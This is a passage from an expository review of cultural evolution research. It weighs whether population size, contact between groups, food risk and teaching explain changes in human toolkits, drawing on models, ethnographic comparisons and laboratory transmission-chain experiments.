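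Powell and colleagues' model has the most trouble explaining why early innovations in Africa disappeared. They acknowledged that the genetic estimates show no fall in Africa's population between 70 and 40 ka, when many of these innovations were missing. They suggested that the method might have missed a temporary crash, perhaps caused by a worsening climate. Without such a crash, or a loss of contact between groups, their model explains only why the innovations appeared.

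### Who copies whom

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) rejected both models in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. Their main objection was that the models' results depend on people seeking out the most skilled person to copy. They cited ethnographic studies in which people in small-scale societies learned crafts mainly from their parents, or from a mix of relatives and neighbors chosen in various ways.

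Krist Vaesen had already tested how much this matters. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) reran both models with other assumptions. Henrich's result survived when skills followed an ordinary bell curve instead of a Gumbel distribution, although the effect of population became somewhat weaker. The result of Powell and colleagues did not survive changes in how learners chose whom to copy after their parents:

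| How people learn | Effect of a larger population on skill |
|---|---|
| Everyone copies the best person (Henrich) | Skill grows faster, though each added person matters less |
| From a parent, then from a skilled adult (Powell and colleagues) | Strong in small populations, slight above about 250 adults |
| From a parent, then from a random adult if that person is better | Slight, and only in very small populations |
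| From a parent, then from an adult of typical skill | None |
| From a parent only | None |

Vaesen also pointed out that assuming people learn from the best teacher is cautious in Henrich's argument but generous in that of Powell and colleagues. Henrich wanted to explain a loss of skills, and if a small population loses skills even when everyone learns from the best teacher, it will surely lose them when people choose worse ones. Powell and colleagues wanted to explain a gain, which the assumption makes easier to get. To explain the Upper Paleolithic this way, they would need evidence that people at the time chose their teachers by skill.

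Henrich and Powell were among the nine authors of a reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016). They argued that the ethnographic studies actually support learning in two stages, in which children learn from their parents and later update what they know if they see somebody doing better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters as well as from their parents. They also argued that even a little copying of successful people is enough. Henrich had shown in 2004 that if a proportion p of learning is from the best person and the rest is from parents, the equation becomes

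change in average skill = p[−α + β(0.577 + ln N)]

Skill then changes more slowly, but the critical number stays the same unless p is zero.

That result relies on the generous assumption that learning from parents causes no loss of skill on average, since the equation gives no change when p is zero. If children lose as much skill when they copy a parent as when they copy the best person, the critical number rises roughly in proportion to 1/p. A little copying of the best is then still enough in principle, but only in a much larger population. A craft that needs 616 learners when everyone copies the best would need about 6,000 if only a tenth did.

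A better defense is that other models reach similar conclusions from different assumptions. Henrich and colleagues cite one by Laurent Lehmann and others in which people have separate traits instead of a level of skill. In that model, larger populations keep more traits even if people copy at random or only from their parents, because everyone who knows a trait is less likely to die without passing it on. How people choose their teachers therefore affects the number of tools they have less than it affects how well they make each one.

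Copying whatever is popular can also change the pace of innovation. In the simulations in *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change*, culture usually accumulated best when people copied each option roughly in proportion to its popularity. When they favored popular options more strongly, improvement came in bursts. An archaeological record with long stable periods and sudden changes could therefore arise without a matching change in population or in the brain.

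### From skill to tools

Vaesen and colleagues questioned whether archaeologists can infer a population's skill from the tools they find. They described a group that catches 100 fish a day with nets. A disease kills some of its members, and the survivors, now less skilled, catch only 90. They might switch to simpler hand lines, as Henrich's explanation requires. But they might also keep their nets because there are fewer people to feed, spend more time practicing, or trade for food. Similarly, a population that gains skill need not make more complicated tools. Inuit hunters attached floats to their harpoons to tire a diving seal, but beyond a certain number, extra floats would only make the harpoon harder to use.

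Henrich and colleagues replied that neither model requires people to prefer complexity. The models describe skill and know-how, and the number of parts in a tool is only one way of measuring them. This answers the criticism of the mathematics, but it does not help an archaeologist decide whether a simpler toolkit means that people had lost know-how or had less use for it.

The two sides also disagreed about the genetic estimates of population size. Vaesen and colleagues cited newer estimates, based on more of the genome, in which Africa's population was shrinking between 90 and 75 ka and Europe's was at a low point when the Upper Paleolithic began. Henrich and colleagues answered that such methods do not separate the size of a population from how divided it is. Less migration between groups preserves more genetic diversity, so a divided population can look like a large one, although in the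 model of Powell and colleagues a divided population would maintain less culture.

This is a good reason to distrust the newer figures, but it also weakens the original match. Powell and colleagues relied on regions where they thought people had mixed freely, including sub-Saharan Africa, although some of its populations were already largely separate by 100 ka.

### The value of some isolation

In the early models, contact between groups always helps. Derex and Mesoudi's *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures* reviews newer models in which contact can also do harm, because people in them can invent things by combining existing techniques as well as by improving them.

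Derex and Mesoudi report that in these models culture accumulates fastest at intermediate levels of connection between groups. A laboratory experiment produced a similar result. For example, one group might make strong glue while another strikes small, sharp blades. If the two never meet, nobody combines the glue and the blades to make a better spear, and either group may lose its craft after a few unlucky deaths. If they had always mixed freely, they might all have settled on the same methods early on and had nothing different to combine. Occasional contact protects them against losses but lets them stay different.

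If this holds for real populations, the history of contact matters as well as its amount. Groups that had lived apart for thousands of years would have had many different techniques to exchange when they met, so a modest increase in contact could have caused rapid change. Africa's populations repeatedly separated and mixed again, so they would have had such opportunities.

The best level of contact probably also depends on how hard the craft is to learn. Derex and Mesoudi note that people may need many demonstrations to learn a difficult skill, so an occasional visitor might not be able to teach it. They also distinguish the ability to maintain complex tools from the need for them. Population limits which tools people can maintain, but even a large, well-connected population has no reason to make tools it does not need.

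### More people, more ideas, more food

In these models, culture does not affect population. But better tools can feed more people, and more people can have more ideas. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) combines the two effects in an economic model covering the last million years.

Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. One inventor's idea can serve everyone, so twice as many people means technology improves twice as fast:

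growth rate of technology = g × P

where P is the population and g is the inventiveness of each person. He also assumed, following the economist Thomas Malthus, that population grows until each person has only enough to live on. If land accounts for a third of the value of production, a 1 percent improvement in technology can support about 3 percent more people. The growth rate of population is therefore also proportional to P:

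growth rate of population = k × P

where k is g divided by land's share of production. This is much faster than exponential growth, in which the rate stays constant. Starting from a population of P₀, the population after t years is

P = P₀ / (1 − kP₀t)

In a hyperbolic growth model, population equals a constant divided by the time left until a fixed date, so the population would become infinite on that date. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the first doubling takes half the time from the model's start to that date.

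The table starts with Kremer's figure of one million people in 300,000 BC, with inventiveness held constant and k set so that the curve reaches infinity in 2030.

| Date | Population from the formula (millions) | Kremer's historical figures (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC | 1 | 1 |
| 25,000 BC | 11 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 BC | 25 | 4 |
| 5000 BC | 43 | 5 |
| AD 1 | 149 | 170 |
| 1500 | 570 | 425 |
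| 1900 | 2,323 | 1,625 |
| 1960 | 4,315 | 3,019 |

The population only doubled in the first 150,000 years, so an observer would have seen almost no change. The later takeoff does not require a new kind of mind or a special triggering event. Actual population growth slowed after the 1960s instead of running to infinity, and Kremer extended the model to account for this by assuming that people choose smaller families as they become richer.

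The formula fits the last 2,000 years reasonably well, but it gives six times too many people just before farming began, the period that matters most for the lag. If it is fitted instead to the ice-age figures, from 300,000 to 25,000 BC, it gives only about 4 million people today. On these figures, the feedback loop between people and ideas was too weak in the ice age to cause the takeoff by itself, and something must have strengthened it around the time farming began.

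Ice-age population figures are little more than educated guesses, and Kremer acknowledged that their errors are large relative to the totals. The date of the takeoff is also very sensitive to these figures, since raising k by only 30 percent makes the model's population become infinite about 90,000 years earlier. The model can show that a long lag followed by a takeoff is possible with constant ability, but it can't show that the lag should have ended when it did.

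Kremer found some independent support for the idea that larger populations develop technology faster in regions that lost contact when the sea rose after the last ice age. In 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The probability of getting that order by chance is 1 in 24. But four regions are a very small sample, and a larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

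The basic model assumes that people never lose knowledge, although the African record suggests that they often did. Kremer noted that if knowledge can be lost, technology could stagnate or decline in a small population. For example, if knowledge decays at a rate d, technology grows at g × P − d, and it declines in any population smaller than d/g. He thought this mattered little for the world as a whole, but it could have mattered a great deal for small Pleistocene populations. A population close to that threshold could have stayed there for a very long time before population and technology began to reinforce each other's growth.

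### A model in which most societies fail

In Kremer's model, takeoff is inevitable as long as people keep their knowledge, but in a more recent model it is rare. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2025) represents a society's technology as a string of ones and zeros, and its needs, problems and goals as a second string. The better the two strings match, the more resources the society produces. Longer strings of problems offer greater rewards, but a long string of technology uses up a lot of resources if it matches badly.

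If the technology is 1011 and the problems are 1010, the strings match at three of four places. The matches yield 3 units of resources, and the mismatch removes 1. The society can use the remaining 2 units for two attempts to change either string by adding, removing or flipping a digit. Some changes survive only if they improve the match, while others survive by chance. A society that uses up its resources, including an initial reserve of 100, can no longer change either string.

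About 98 percent of the simulated societies ended this way. This figure does not estimate how often real societies fail, because the simulations included many settings where chance was too strong for anything useful to last. When chance was too weak, so that nearly every change had to improve the match between technology and needs, most of the surviving societies stayed very simple because their technology already suited their few needs.

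Sustained growth required both strong selection for useful changes and enough randomness to keep creating new problems. Growth could then accelerate, because a society with more resources could try more changes and so find more improvements. Even under favorable settings, some societies took off while others that started with equally short strings collapsed or stayed simple, so a long delay could be partly due to luck.

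Winters and Charbonneau did not include population directly. More people would provide extra resources, but so could writing or a new source of energy such as coal. Each simulated society was also isolated, so none could recover a lost technique from its neighbors, as real foragers sometimes could.

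## Comparisons of toolkits across populations

If population size limits how much culture people can keep, as the models suggest, larger populations should have more tools and more complicated ones. Anthropologists can test this with descriptions of the tools that foragers, farmers and herders used before factory goods replaced them. The results differ between foragers and farmers, and researchers disagree about whether the forager studies measured the right population.

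### Counting tools and their parts

Most of these studies use a scoring method that the American anthropologist Wendell Oswalt published in the 1970s. Oswalt counted the tools people use directly to get food, and the different kinds of part in each tool, which he called "technounits". A stick for prying clams off a reef has one technounit, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever, used in the Pacific islands, has 16. Identical parts count once, so adding more of the same bamboo slats would not raise the trap's score.

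A toolkit's richness is the number of tools in it, and its complexity is the total number of technounits, or parts, in those tools. A toolkit with only the stick and the trap would have a richness of 2, a complexity of 17 and an average of 8.5 technounits per tool.

Counting a tool's parts works for any well-described tool, but it doesn't measure the skill needed to make or use the tool. A boomerang is a single piece of wood, so it scores the same as a clam stick. Henrich and colleagues argue that the count is a reasonable proxy for know-how if tools with more parts are harder to learn and remember.

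### Ten island societies

Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared the fishing and shellfishing gear of ten Pacific island societies around the time of early European contact. They chose islands because earlier tests had used groups on continents, where nobody had measured contact between neighbors. They rated each society's contact with other islands as low or high. *Poisson Regression* (2025), a statistics tutorial, reprints their data:

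| Society | Population | Contact | Tools | Average parts per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | Low | 13 | 3.2 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | Low | 22 | 4.7 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | Low | 24 | 4.0 |
| Yap | 4,791 | High | 43 | 5.0 |
| Lau Fiji | 7,400 | High | 33 | 5.0 |
| Trobriand | 8,000 | High | 19 | 4.0 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | High | 40 | 3.8 |
| Manus | 13,000 | Low | 28 | 6.6 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | High | 55 | 5.4 |
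| Hawaii | 275,000 | Low | 71 | 6.6 |

The tutorial fits a curve to these figures in which the number of tools rises in proportion to population raised to the power of about 0.26. Since 10^0.26 is about 1.8, a society with ten times as many people should have about 1.8 times as many tools, or between 1.6 and 2.1 times allowing for uncertainty. Doubling the number of tools would take about 14 times as many people.

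Societies with high contact also had about a third more tools than societies of the same population with low contact, though the plausible range is 7 to 66 percent. Yap, which had high contact, had 15 more tools than low-contact Manus, with little more than a third of the people.

Hawaii, which had almost 16 times the population of the next largest society, does not account for the whole pattern. Among the other nine societies, the logarithms of population and tool number still have a correlation of 0.72, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But the sample is small, and large islands differ from small ones in other ways. Vaesen and colleagues point out that larger societies tend to have specialists, such as carpenters, who can master more complicated work because they practice it all the time. Specialization could therefore produce the same pattern even if the number of people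 learning each craft made no difference.

Henrich and colleagues, including Kline and Boyd, reply that specialization is partly a result of accumulated know-how, because people have a reason to divide up knowledge once there is too much for one person to learn. That is plausible, but it means the island data cannot separate the two effects.

### Foragers and the risk of going hungry

Mark Collard, an archaeologist at Simon Fraser University in Canada, has led most of the tests on foragers. In 2005 he and colleagues compared 20 groups from several parts of the world. Population did not predict the richness or complexity of the groups' toolkits, but temperature and yearly plant growth did. The researchers used temperature and plant growth as indirect measures of the risk that food would run out.

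The archaeologist Robin Torrence argued that the risk of going hungry affects how specialized people's tools are. A specialized tool usually works better than a general one, but it has more parts and takes longer to make. The extra work is worthwhile for people who depend on a few animals in a short season, because a missed kill can leave them hungry. People with many other things to eat can manage with a plain spear.

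*Risk, mobility or population size?* (Collard, Buchanan and colleagues, 2013) then covered 85 forager groups in western North America. It broadened the test from food-getting tools to 99 items and techniques, only 22 of which involved getting food. The groups had between 20 and 53 of the 99, with an average of 33.

Rainfall in the driest month was the best predictor of how many kinds of technology a group had, and groups with drier dry seasons had more (a correlation of −0.37). Population had a weak negative correlation (−0.22), the opposite of what the demographic hypothesis predicts, but it was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. How far people moved each year made no difference among the 59 groups with data on it. The rainfall result held when Collard and colleagues accounted for language family and whether a group had specialist traders.

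Rainfall still accounted for only 13 percent of the variation between groups, so risk is far from a full explanation. The risk hypothesis also fails in the Pacific Northwest, where an earlier study by Collard and other colleagues found that the inland plateau was riskier than the coast, but its people did not have the richer and more complex toolkits the hypothesis predicts. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) therefore goes too far in claiming that all the data on forager artifacts support the hypothesis.

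### Farmers and herders

*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 societies that grew crops or kept animals. Population size correlated with the number of food-related tools (0.52) and with the total number of parts in those tools (0.63). Rainfall and temperature had no significant effect.

This supports Kline and Boyd with a larger sample, although both samples include Malekula, Tikopia and Chuuk. It also has the same weakness, because Collard and colleagues did not take specialization into account.

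They suggested three reasons why foragers might differ. Producing food might itself change what drives technology. Foragers might have stronger customs of sharing information, which would make up for small populations. Or population size might matter only above some threshold. The largest group in the 20-group forager study had about 12,000 people, and many of the farming societies were much larger.

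### How much a null result shows

A study with too few groups can miss a real effect. The table gives the approximate chance of detecting a true correlation of a given size at the conventional 5 percent significance level, assuming accurate measurements.

| Sample | Groups | Smallest significant correlation | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 |
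|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific islands | 10 | 0.63 | 13% | 31% |
| Foragers worldwide | 20 | 0.44 | 25% | 62% |
| Farmers and herders | 40 | 0.31 | 47% | 92% |
| Foragers of western North America | 85 | 0.21 | 80% | over 99% |

The null result from 20 foraging groups is weak evidence that population and tools are unrelated among foragers. Even if the relationship were as strong as it was among farmers, a study of that size would miss it more than a third of the time.

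The North American result is harder to dismiss because a shortage of groups cannot explain the lack of a positive effect. With 85 groups, a correlation of −0.22 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.41 to −0.01, which excludes any positive relationship. Part of the negative correlation may arise because places with plenty of food support more people and give them less need for elaborate tools. To defend the demographic hypothesis against this study, its supporters have to argue that the study measured population wrongly.

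### Who belongs to the population

Henrich and colleagues argue that the size of a named group is the wrong measure, because the population in the models includes everyone who learns from one another. The Penan, foragers in Borneo, lure pigs and deer by imitating macaque calls. Their best practitioners learned this from Kenyah people on another river, who said they had learned it from Punan hunters. A count of the Penan alone would leave out the people from whom they got the technique.

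The North American groups were also in close contact. The Yurok, Karok and Hupa of northern California used the same money, made of shells from British Columbia. Baskets, bows and obsidian spread widely across the region. Yet Collard and colleagues treated these three peoples as separate cases, along with nine groups of Shoshone and four of Paiute. Joseph Jorgensen, who compiled the data on technology, had split some Shoshone who spoke the same language into separate groups only because they lived in different areas. Henrich and colleagues compare this to counting the kinds of tools in American cities. A small city has much the same tools as a large one, but this does not show that its people could have invented them alone.

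The population figures are doubtful too. Henrich and colleagues compared the estimates Collard's team used for 15 Californian groups with another set and found only one exact match. The estimates for the North Foothills Yokuts were 360 and 3,900, and those for the Mono Lake Paiute were 170 and 7,032. The logarithms of the two sets have a correlation of only 0.30 across all 15 groups, but 0.83 without these two. The figures therefore still have some value, but a few errors this large could hide a moderate effect.

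Collard and colleagues had anticipated the objection about contact. They argued that neighbors on a continent often compete for the same resources and may keep useful techniques to themselves, while Pacific islanders made great efforts to visit and trade with one another. They also checked whether groups living close together had similar numbers of technologies, which the researchers would expect if neighbors shared a lot, and found no significant relationship.

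Comparing the number of technologies each group has is a weak check, because two neighbors might each have 30 technologies with none in common, while another pair might have 20 and 40, with the larger set including all of the smaller one. A better test is the proportion of technologies that two groups share. Henrich and colleagues cite a study by Peter Jordan and Stephen Shennan that found that closer groups in the region had much more similar technology, even after allowing for similar environments.

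Research on living foragers also suggests that the named group is the wrong unit of comparison. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes households that move between camps and friendships between unrelated families that connect many camps in a wider network. Hadza foragers in Tanzania and Ache foragers in Paraguay learn crafts, including toolmaking, from people well outside their own bands.

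This defense makes the demographic hypothesis harder to test. If nobody can say in advance which people share ideas, supporters can explain away any null result with unmeasured contact. Collard and colleagues note that their study of farmers and herders found an effect using the same kind of raw population estimate. Henrich and colleagues answer that many of those societies were better units because they had their own languages and their members usually married one another. The distinction is reasonable, but they drew it after seeing the results. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* (2023) simulates how contact could alter the link between population size and the number of tools. To test this among real foragers, researchers would need to record who learned from whom.

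The disagreement also affects how to interpret the overall count of studies. In 2016 Vaesen and colleagues, including Collard, counted eight studies that had tested population alongside at least one other explanation. Two supported the population explanation and six did not. *Expanding the causal menu* cites a later count by Collard and other colleagues, in which more than two-thirds of tests failed to support it. Henrich and colleagues object that several of the six negative studies in the 2016 count reused the same or very similar data, and that one contained no test. They also cite positive results which that count left out, such as a finding that larger Polynesian populations gain new words faster and smaller ones lose words faster. Those results make it more likely that population affects culture in general, but they provide little evidence about foragers' tools.

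### Tasmania

Contact with other populations is much less of a problem when studying Tasmania's toolkit, because Tasmania has been an island since the sea rose between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich put its population at about 4,000. He argued that over some 8,000 years of isolation Tasmanians probably lost boomerangs, spear-throwers, nets, fishing spears, barbed spears, bone tools, tools with handles and warm clothing.

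Vaesen and colleagues dispute both the losses and Henrich's explanation for them. They say that bone points are the only artifacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, probably about 4,000 years ago. Most of the other items on Henrich's list were made of wood, fiber or skin, which rot, so archaeologists can hardly show that Tasmanians ever had them. People on the mainland may have invented some of them after the rising sea cut Tasmania off. In that case Tasmanians failed to gain those tools rather than losing them. A small, isolated population could explain that too, since it would have fewer inventors and no neighbors to borrow from.

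Bone points were easy to make by breaking a long bone and grinding the end on a rough stone. After Tasmanians gave them up, they still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, all of which were harder to make. Henrich's model of why such skills disappear, however, predicts that the harder crafts would be lost first.

Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper, but their general argument that a tool may be useful only as part of a larger set applies there. People who forget how to make bowstrings will soon stop making arrows, however easy arrows are to make. Similarly, if Tasmanians used bone points to sew fitted clothing, they would have had no use for the points once they stopped making the clothes. But they might have stopped making the clothes because the climate had warmed, not because they had forgotten how. The long delay is another difficulty,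 since Tasmanians kept making bone points for at least 6,000 years, or about 200 generations, after the sea rose. A slow decline could account for that delay, but so could many other causes. Tasmania is therefore poor evidence that isolation reduced a toolkit, though it illustrates how that might happen.

Dwight Read offers two counterexamples from Greenland in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*. The Polar Inuit and the Inuit of Angmagssalik, on the east coast, each had only a few hundred people to learn from, yet both had complex tools. These cases show that a few hundred people can maintain a complex toolkit, at least for a time, when their lives depend on it, but not that so few could have developed one, because Inuit over a much larger area made similar tools. Henrich, by contrast, argued in 2006 that isolated foragers tend to have simpler toolkits than the temperature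 where they live would predict.

### From recent foragers to the Pleistocene

Collard and colleagues extended their North American findings to the Paleolithic, when everyone was a forager. They saw little reason to think population affected the technology of these early foragers if it does not affect that of recent ones. They thought it more likely that tools changed as people adjusted to different levels of risk.

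For recent foragers, risk is the better-supported predictor, and the size of the group an ethnographer described predicts little or nothing. But this does not rule out population as a cause of the first lag. The North American groups belonged to trading networks that covered much of the western side of the continent, so even the smallest could borrow from thousands of other people. Hardly any groups in the sample were as isolated as the people of Ranis, so comparing them cannot show how isolation affects toolkits.

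Risk also does not easily explain a lasting increase in technology. *Expanding the causal menu* notes that the climate became much less stable about 800,000 years ago, so the risk of running out of food must have risen and fallen many times since. If people made complex tools whenever that risk rose, the tools should have come and gone with the climate. This fits some of the losses in southern Africa, but it does not explain why ornaments and complex tools eventually became common and remained so, unless people had also become better at keeping what they invented.

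Archaeological evidence allows a more direct test, since it comes from the period in question. *Stabilization of cultural innovations depends on population density* compares rock art sites around the world with climate-based estimates of ancient population density. Its model treats a new practice like an infection, which dies out unless each community passes it on to enough others, so rock art becomes established only above a critical density. This model fit the data better than one in which the chance of finding art rises in proportion to population, and better than one in which the two are unrelated.

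This is some support for a threshold among Pleistocene foragers, but it depends on estimates of density that nobody can check directly. Density is also an imperfect measure of contact, because sparse populations usually travel farther. The model assumes that encounters between communities increase with the square root of density, so quadrupling density only doubles contact. Its developers concede that the evidence for this relationship is fairly weak, although changing the assumption made little difference to the critical density.

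Collard and colleagues proposed a different threshold for toolkits, at or above the size of the largest forager groups. If it exists, population could have had little effect on tools until farming allowed societies to grow beyond it. The threshold would then help explain why technology grew rapidly after the second lag, but not why the first lag ended.

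## Laboratory experiments on copying, teaching and group size

Comparisons of real toolkits are hard to interpret because nobody recorded who learned from whom. In a laboratory, researchers can give one learner a single teacher and another five, or forbid a teacher to speak, and then measure how much of a skill survives. Many of these experiments use a transmission chain, in which each person learns a task from the one before and passes it on to the next.

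### The ratchet argument

The American psychologist Michael Tomasello argued that the ratchet depends on faithful copying. Sterelny (2023), in *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise*, explains why, using the example of an adze, a stone blade fixed to a wooden shaft. Most improvements to an adze are small, such as a more reliable glue. A learner who picks up only the general design will miss the new glue, and the improvement will be lost when its inventor dies. A learner who copies what most people do will also miss it, because at first hardly anyone uses it.

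A simple calculation shows how much small errors could matter. Suppose a technique has ten steps and pupils learn each step correctly 90 percent of the time. A pupil then has a 35 percent chance of learning the whole technique, and the chance that it passes intact through ten people in a row is about 1 in 38,000. If pupils learn each step correctly 99 percent of the time, the chance of it passing intact through ten people rises to 37 percent. Having more pupils also helps. Even at 90 percent accuracy, a master with five pupils has an 88 percent chance that at least one of them learns every step. The calculation assumes that pupils never work out a missed step for themselves.

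Tomasello's collaborator Claudio Tennie uses the term "latent solutions" for behaviors that each individual could reinvent unaided. If everything a group does is a latent solution, its members may still learn from one another, but their way of life will change only when their abilities or surroundings do. On this view, the sameness of Acheulean tools suggests that their makers had at most a rudimentary ability to copy. Tomasello and Tennie think cumulative culture required a late-evolving capacity for imitation, which means reproducing another person's actions and not just their results.

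Children copy very closely. Caldwell and Millen (2010), in *Human Cumulative Culture in the Laboratory*, describe an experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten in which an adult performed some pointless actions while taking a reward out of a box. Chimpanzees left out the pointless actions, while children aged three and four copied them all. But when Emma Flynn repeated the task with chains of five or six children, the pointless actions soon disappeared. The children may have trusted other children less than they would an adult.

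Close copying may also involve more understanding than it seems. In another experiment, children saw an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with the forehead. György Gergely and Ildikó Király reanalyzed the results and found that the children lifted the lamp to their heads instead of bowing toward it as the adult had. Sterelny and Hiscock note that these children had identified a goal and found their own movements for reaching it.

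### Bumblebees and chimpanzees

Two experiments published in 2024 tested whether animals can learn things from others that they do not work out alone. Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box containing sugar water. To open it, a bee had to push aside one tab, for no reward, before it could push a second tab and reach the sugar. Bees that had access to the box for up to 24 days never opened it. The researchers trained a few bees by temporarily rewarding the first step, then let untrained bees forage alongside them. Five of the 15 untrained bees learned to open the box without ever being rewarded for the first step.

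Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave 66 chimpanzees at a Zambian sanctuary a machine that released peanuts. To work it, a chimpanzee had to fetch a ball, hold open a drawer, put the ball inside and close the drawer. None managed this in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, 14 others learned the skill.

These results weaken the claim that only humans can learn from others what they would not discover alone. But failing for weeks or months does not prove that no bee or chimpanzee could find the solution alone. Humans also supplied both inventions, and no animal improved them. The experiments therefore tested social learning but not the invention that cumulative culture also requires.

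Wild chimpanzees may also copy loosely for social reasons. According to *The origins of human cumulative culture*, low-ranking chimpanzees seldom get to watch a skilled animal closely for long. Chimpanzees learn to soak up water with moss by reusing sponges that others have thrown away. Yet young chimpanzees with tolerant mothers imitate infant care, using stones as dolls. Humans still accumulate far more technology than chimpanzees do. The chimpanzees of the Taï forest in Ivory Coast have 16 tools with 30 parts in total, while the Hadza, who have the simplest toolkit of any living foragers, have 39 tools with 92 parts.

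### Passing on stoneworking

Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, tested how well people pass on the skill of striking Oldowan flakes. They recruited 184 students at the University of St Andrews and arranged them in chains. A trained experimenter taught the first student in each chain. Each student had five minutes to learn, then tried to make as many good flakes as possible from one core before teaching the next student.

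The researchers ran six chains of up to five or ten people under each of five conditions. Each condition in the table also allowed everything in the row above it. The figures are estimates for the first student in a chain.

| Condition | What it added | Usable flakes | Total quality score | Chance that a blow produced a usable flake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Seeing the tutor's finished flakes | 16 | 13.0 | 3% |
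| Imitation or emulation | Watching the tutor work | 18 | 15.7 | 4% |
| Basic teaching | The tutor could slow down and adjust the pupil's grip | 20 | 15.4 | 6% |
| Gestural teaching | Any gestures | 22 | 19.8 | 7% |
| Verbal teaching | Speech | 25 | 23.6 | 10% |

Watching the tutor helped little, if at all. A hammerstone moves fast, so an onlooker can easily miss exactly where it lands and at what angle. A teacher can slow the blow down or point to the right spot. A teacher who can speak can also name what matters, such as the "platform angle" between the surface the knapper strikes and the side of the core.

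Even with speech, the skill declined quickly as it passed from student to student. By the fifth student, performance was about the same in every condition. Advice about the platform angle soon disappeared from the students' conversations, while simpler advice about the edge of the core lasted longer.

Morgan and colleagues used these results to explain why Oldowan tools changed so little for about 700,000 years. If toolmakers learned mainly by watching, they would have lost most improvements before these spread. The more regular tools of the Acheulean would then imply that people had begun to teach and perhaps had a simple form of language. The researchers also suggested that toolmaking itself favored the evolution of language, because every step from watching to speaking brought some benefit.

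The argument for teaching is stronger than the argument for speech. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, found that people who learned from speech alone made worse tools than those who learned from gestures alone or from gestures and speech. The researchers concluded that speech is unlikely to have evolved as an aid to toolmaking.

Five minutes is also very little time for a craft that people usually learn over years. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge that results from the different conditions might converge with enough practice, though they expect more time to widen the differences at first. Using students as stand-ins for early toolmakers is another problem, because people who have learned through language all their lives may be unusually bad at learning without it.

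If the researchers are right, teaching began well over a million years before *Homo sapiens*. In that case, a lack of teaching could not explain the first lag, although later improvements in language might still have helped end it.

### Improvement without teaching or understanding

In an earlier experiment, from 2009, Caldwell and Millen asked chains of people to fold paper planes that would fly as far as possible. Later planes flew farther than earlier ones even when people saw only finished planes and received no teaching. But when Helen Wasielewski asked groups to build devices from reed and clay to hold a weight, groups that watched others at work improved and those that saw only finished devices did not.

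The difference probably lies in the tasks. People can work out how a paper plane was folded by looking at it, and most students have made one before. A clay object shows less about how it was made. Close observation therefore seems to matter most when the finished product does not reveal the process, as is the case for many ancient techniques, such as mixing glue or heating stone.

People can also improve a tool without knowing why it works. ASU News' *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (2019) describes an experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues in which participants moved weights along a wheel's four spokes to make it roll down a ramp faster. Each person in a chain of five saw the previous person's last two arrangements and the speeds they produced. The wheels became faster along the chains, but participants became no better at predicting which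 of two wheels would roll faster.

In a second version, participants could also write down a theory for the next person, but this did not help. The wheel's speed depended on how close the weights were to the hub and how they were balanced around it, and people who inherited a theory about one of these factors tended to neglect the other.

The wheel is a favorable case because everyone could see at once whether a change had worked. People who prepare manioc, a root that contains cyanide compounds, get much less feedback. Sterelny describes how they scrape, grate and wash it and let the starch stand for days before cooking it. Few of them know why each step matters, and someone who skips a step may not discover the mistake for a long time. In such cases, faithful copying is safer than experimenting.

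### Experiments on group size

Derex and colleagues (2013) tested the demographic hypothesis with a computer game. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* reports that 366 male students played in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. After seeing how to draw a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, they made these tools over 15 rounds and could learn from others in their group. In larger groups, tools were less likely to get worse and more likely to improve, and players were more likely to keep making both kinds.

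Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalyzed the data and argued that larger groups had done worse. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, responded by estimating that a player acting alone had an 80 percent chance of making only arrowheads by the last round. The table compares the results with those implied by this estimate.

| Players per group | Groups | Groups in which nobody made a net in the last round | Expected number if players acted independently |
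|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

Nets survived in fewer than half of the pairs but in 11 of the 12 largest groups. The expected numbers are close to the actual ones, so larger groups kept the net mainly because they had more people who might still be making it. Individuals in larger groups were not significantly more likely to make one (p = 0.11). The expected numbers depend on the estimate of 80 percent, however. The pairs alone suggest 73 percent, and on that figure the larger groups lost the net slightly more often than expected. On either figure, a craft was more likely to survive in a larger group, even if its members were no more skilled.

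In *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues varied the number of teachers instead. In their first experiment, people learned to use image-editing software from either one or five members of the previous generation. Over ten generations, only those with five teachers improved. In the second experiment, which began with trained experts, people learned to tie complex knots. Skills declined in both conditions, but faster among those with a single teacher. In the last generation of both experiments, everyone with five teachers did better than everyone with one.

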